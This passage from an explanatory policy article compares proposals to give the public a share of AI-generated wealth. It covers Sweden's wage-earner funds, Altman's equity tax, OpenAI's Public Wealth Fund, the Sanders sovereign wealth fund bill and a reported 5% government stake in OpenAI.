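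The two sides also disagree about whether labour's share of income has fallen. Acemoglu and colleagues report that it fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017 in private non-farm businesses. Michel measures it across the whole economy, after taxes and depreciation, and finds it close to its historical average of 69%. Both could be right about the past, but Altman's argument is about the future. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, estimate that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if income did not shift from labour to capital, which the current system taxes less. This supports Altman's account of the problem, though not necessarily his solution. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that strengthening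 existing taxes on capital income would probably work better than a special tax on AI.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Altman predicted that his system would be "enormously popular", but at the seminar he said he knew too little to judge its political chances. Sweden had considered a similar levy in the 1970s. In *Employee Investment Funds*, Meidner (1978) set out a plan he had drawn up for the country's main trade union confederation. The unions held back wage demands at the most profitable companies to keep pay equal across the economy, which left those companies with extra profits. Meidner wanted to give workers a share of those profits, spread wealth and increase employees' influence.

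Every year, companies above a certain size would have issued new shares worth 10–20% of their profits to union-run funds. Altman's tax would be heavier, since a company worth 20 times its yearly profits would owe shares worth half of those profits.

The levy never became law. Social Democratic leaders thought it too radical, and in 1981 the party replaced it with a plan for funds that would buy shares on the market with tax money (Westerberg 2022, *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*). Employers campaigned against even this version. Between September 1981 and August 1982, public opposition rose from 38% to 57%. In October 1983, at least 75,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history.

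Five funds began work in 1984, and none could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. By the end of 1991 they together owned 2.6% of the stock market. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that the funds had generally met their financial targets but had given workers little influence. Westerberg found that they had slightly missed their targets. The two findings differ largely because Pontusson and Kuruvilla's data end in 1989, before share prices fell.

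A centre-right government decided in 1991 to abolish the funds. It gave their assets to research foundations and venture capital funds, partly so that a later government could not reverse the abolition. One of the venture capital funds later invested in private schools and hospitals.

Swedish employers were most alarmed that union-run funds might one day control companies. Altman's design avoids this by giving the shares to individual citizens. A later government would also find it harder to take back shares that people already held in their accounts, but that government could easily stop the yearly tax. Swedish companies also fought hard against a much milder plan.

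## From a tax on all large companies to public stakes in AI firms, 2024 to 2026

Altman still wants citizens to own part of what AI produces, but he has changed his mind about what they should own. In May 2024, on the All-In podcast, he wondered whether there might be "universal basic compute" rather than basic income. Everyone would get a slice of the computing capacity behind a future OpenAI model, which they could use, sell or donate to something like cancer research.

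A slice of computing capacity is a riskier asset than a company share. According to Altman's figures, the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so a fixed amount of AI use worth $1,000 today would sell for about $100 next year. A fixed percentage of all capacity would hold its value better, but only if demand grew as fast as prices fell.

In an April 2026 interview, Altman said he believed in basic income less than he once had and preferred collective ownership. In a study he helped fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. His shift is smaller than it sounds, since the 2021 plan already paid mostly in shares. The larger change since then is in who would hold the shares and which companies would provide them.

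### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas that included a Public Wealth Fund. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes its terms, which are brief:

- **Funding.** OpenAI leaves it to governments and the AI industry to agree on where the money would come from. The paper names no tax, rate or contributor.
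- **Holdings.** The fund "could invest in diversified, long-term assets", including AI companies and the many other firms that use AI.
- **Payments.** Returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". The paper gives no amount.

Gardels suggests using Altman's 2.5% tax to finance the fund, but OpenAI's proposal does not adopt it. Elsewhere in the paper, as Fortune reported, OpenAI suggests higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest, or "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns". In 2021 Altman argued against relying on profit taxes, because companies can disguise their profits or move them abroad.

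A fund that paid out only its returns would also have to be far larger than the 2021 fund, which would hand out everything it collected each year. If it paid out 4% of its value annually, it would need about $84 trillion, more than all listed US companies were worth in September 2026, to give 250 million adults $13,500 each. Even $1,000 each would require a fund of $6.25 trillion.

Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing copy presented as policy. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The company offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work on them, and by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses. The criticism is fair for the fund at least, because nobody can estimate what the fund would cost OpenAI or pay to citizens until someone decides who contributes.

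### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a compulsory levy in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced in the US Senate as bill S. 4825. The bill lists OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, among the industry leaders who support such a fund, although neither had proposed terms like his.

Each large AI company would issue enough new shares to give the fund half of the company. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion, and someone who owned 10% would then own 5%. Altman's tax would take about 27 years to dilute shareholders that much.

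The tax has a recurring part, though Sanders calls it one-time. Whenever the company later issued shares, including shares for employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. This would make it very expensive to raise money by selling shares, and so would push AI companies toward debt. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it now owned by the fund, sells $10 billion of shares to build a data centre. The fund pays nothing and still owns half the company, including the data centre. The other existing shareholders break even only if the data centre is worth $20 billion, twice what it cost. If the company borrows the $10 billion or uses its own cash, they break even at $10 billion.

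The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A company over that threshold would owe half of its shares, even if it exceeded the threshold by only $1 million. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the fund would take half of the AI company only.

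Senator Bernie Sanders's estimate of the fund's size depends on this broad definition. His office puts it at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, so the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion together. Half of OpenAI would supply only about 6% of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and the AI operations of large technology companies, whose shares many Americans hold in their retirement accounts.

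A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its directors could pursue them even at other shareholders' expense. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, but it could not pass one alone. Because the fund would receive half of every class of share, founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes.

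Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on direct payments and on services such as healthcare, education and housing. Sanders's office says this could provide more than $1,000 for every person in the country, including children. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the payment is not guaranteed, because Congress would have to approve the spending and could put all of it into services.

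Raising cash for the payouts is also a problem. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares. If the money came from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay shareholders $700 billion a year, or 5% of their value, for the fund's half to reach $350 billion. Fast-growing AI companies usually reinvest their cash. The commission could choose to sell some shares or press for dividends, but either would work against one of the bill's aims, since selling shares would give up votes and paying dividends would take money from investment.

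Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would not lose any money it had invested. But the fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value, and its payments would shrink. Such payments can vary widely. Alaska's oil fund paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's findings.

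### Trump's remarks and the 5% idea

On 5 June 2026, two weeks before Sanders introduced his bill, President Trump publicly discussed stakes that companies would give up voluntarily. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the White House had been talking with Altman for more than a year. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plan had no legal mechanism, although the administration had already taken stakes in other companies, including Intel.

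eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes a Semafor report that officials considered at least two places to put the shares: a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The accounts would make individuals the owners, as in Altman's original plan, but would leave out most adults.

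In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, The Irish Times, 2026). Altman had also suggested that other leading AI companies do the same (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026).

The White House had released no details of any such stakes as of July, according to *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers dated 28 August. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, a column for the October issue of Prospect, Zuckerman (2026) still treated the fund as something Trump might create.

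OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to 2027, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Until the company lists, any stake it gave the government would be hard to value or sell.

Sanders's bill has not become law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though the general idea has supporters in both parties. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

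The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's levy in court if a later Congress passed it. One likely argument is that the levy is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires to be divided among the states by population. Sanders calls it an excise, which is exempt from that rule, but a court might disagree. Altman's 2021 plan would face the same problem, most clearly with its land tax, because a tax on land is the standard example of a direct tax. He wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate, and it could also settle this question.

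### How the proposals compare

| | American Equity Fund (2021) | OpenAI's paper (April 2026) | 5% idea (July 2026) | Sanders bill (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory?** | Yes | Undecided | No | Yes |
| **Who contributes** | All companies above an unstated value, and landowners | Undecided | OpenAI and other leading AI companies | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI receipts |
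| **How often** | 2.5% every year | Undecided | 5%, once | 50% once, plus half of all later share issues |
| **Who holds the shares** | Individual citizens | A public fund | A government fund, in the reported version | A federal fund |
| **Who votes them** | Not stated | Not stated | No published terms | A commission of seven |
| **What citizens get** | Shares and cash each year, about $13,500 by Altman's estimate | Possibly the fund's returns | No published terms | About $1,000 a year each in payments or services, if Congress approves |

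The 5% idea is by far the smallest of the proposals with a stated rate. Investors valued OpenAI at about $852 billion in mid-2026, so 5% was worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $320 per US household. That is a one-time sum, while Altman's estimate for 2031 was $13,500 per adult every year. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value annually, each adult would get about $8.50 a year.

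Most of the gap comes from the number of contributing companies. Altman's yearly 2.5% tax would raise only about $85 per adult if it applied to OpenAI alone. Contributions from OpenAI's rivals would help, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be worth trillions of dollars. But for a 5% gift to be worth $13,500 per adult even once, the contributing companies would need a combined value of $67.5 trillion, about 86% of the value of all listed US companies in September 2026.

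If the wealth from AI went mainly to companies other than AI developers, the narrower plans would also pay least when they were most needed. Competition might force developers to sell their models cheaply, and the gains would then go to the banks, retailers and drug companies that use them. A fund that held shares only in AI developers would miss those gains. Altman's 2021 fund would share in them, as would the diversified holdings in OpenAI's paper.

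### A regulator that owns what it regulates

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that a government with shares in AI companies cannot be a neutral regulator. He points out that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Axios similarly notes that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, so the government would gain from helping the company grow.

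The government already has such an incentive, however, because it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax, and a 5% stake adds only modestly to it. Favouritism is the more serious danger. Corporate tax gives the government an interest in the success of all profitable companies, but shares in OpenAI would give it a reason to prefer OpenAI to a new competitor. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, warns that government ownership could protect incumbents and says the federal government has never before taken direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms. Holding shares in every large company, as in the 2021 plan, would reduce this problem, although the fund would still exclude small companies.

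Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and he argues that votes inside the companies would give it that power. His bill bars commissioners from owning shares in AI companies, requires them to publish their votes every quarter and forbids them to coordinate competing companies. These rules deal with personal corruption better than with the fund's own conflict of interest. If the commission slowed a company down for safety reasons, the company's shares would probably fall, and so would the payments voters had come to expect. Congress could instead regulate the company without owning any of it.

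### Bailouts and favours

Public ownership might also lead investors to expect a rescue if an AI company failed. Lenders would then charge the company less interest than its risks justified, and taxpayers could end up with the losses. Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for this kind of insurance, against weak profits and Chinese competition as well as regulation. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from supporting failing AI companies, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from the ordinary budget.

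Voluntary gifts also raise the suspicion that companies are getting something in return, since directors who give away 5% of a company normally have to justify it to shareholders. The return might be protection from a larger tax. A 5% gift costs shareholders a tenth as much as Sanders's tax, so it would be worth making if it reduced the chance of such a tax by a little over ten percentage points. Other possible returns, such as government contracts or lenient regulation, would be worse for the public. A compulsory tax at the same rate for every company, as in both the 2021 plan and the Sanders bill, leaves less room for such bargains.

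Governments elsewhere own parts of AI companies. The Congressional Research Service cites China, whose state-backed funds often get a say in company decisions, and the United Kingdom, which launched a £500 million AI fund in 2026. But those governments buy their shares with public money, so a company has less reason to expect a favour on top of the money.

### Shares that stay with the state

In Altman's 2021 plan, the government would distribute the shares every year. A permanent fund would keep them, and each new administration could try to change how the fund voted its shares, invested or spent. The stakes the Trump administration has already acquired are a poor precedent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they lack the oversight Congress attached to the 2008 bank rescue, which had a special inspector general, a congressional panel and regular audits. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic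 advisers, called the stakes "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". DeHaven notes that no formal fund exists and that a president cannot create one by executive order.

Supporters of permanent funds can reply that Alaska's fund has paid residents for decades. A fund also prevents poorer citizens from selling their shares early and missing later gains. DeHaven answers that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled, whereas AI companies belong to their shareholders.

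Sanders disputes that they built their wealth alone. In his summary of the bill, he argues that AI depends on humanity's books, songs, photographs and conversations, and quotes Altman saying much the same. This resembles Henry George's case for taxing land, whose value the surrounding community helps to create. It is a good argument for a public claim on the companies that train AI models on this material. But it does not explain why the share should be 50%, and it is much weaker for chipmakers and data-centre operators, which would have to supply much of Sanders's $7 trillion.
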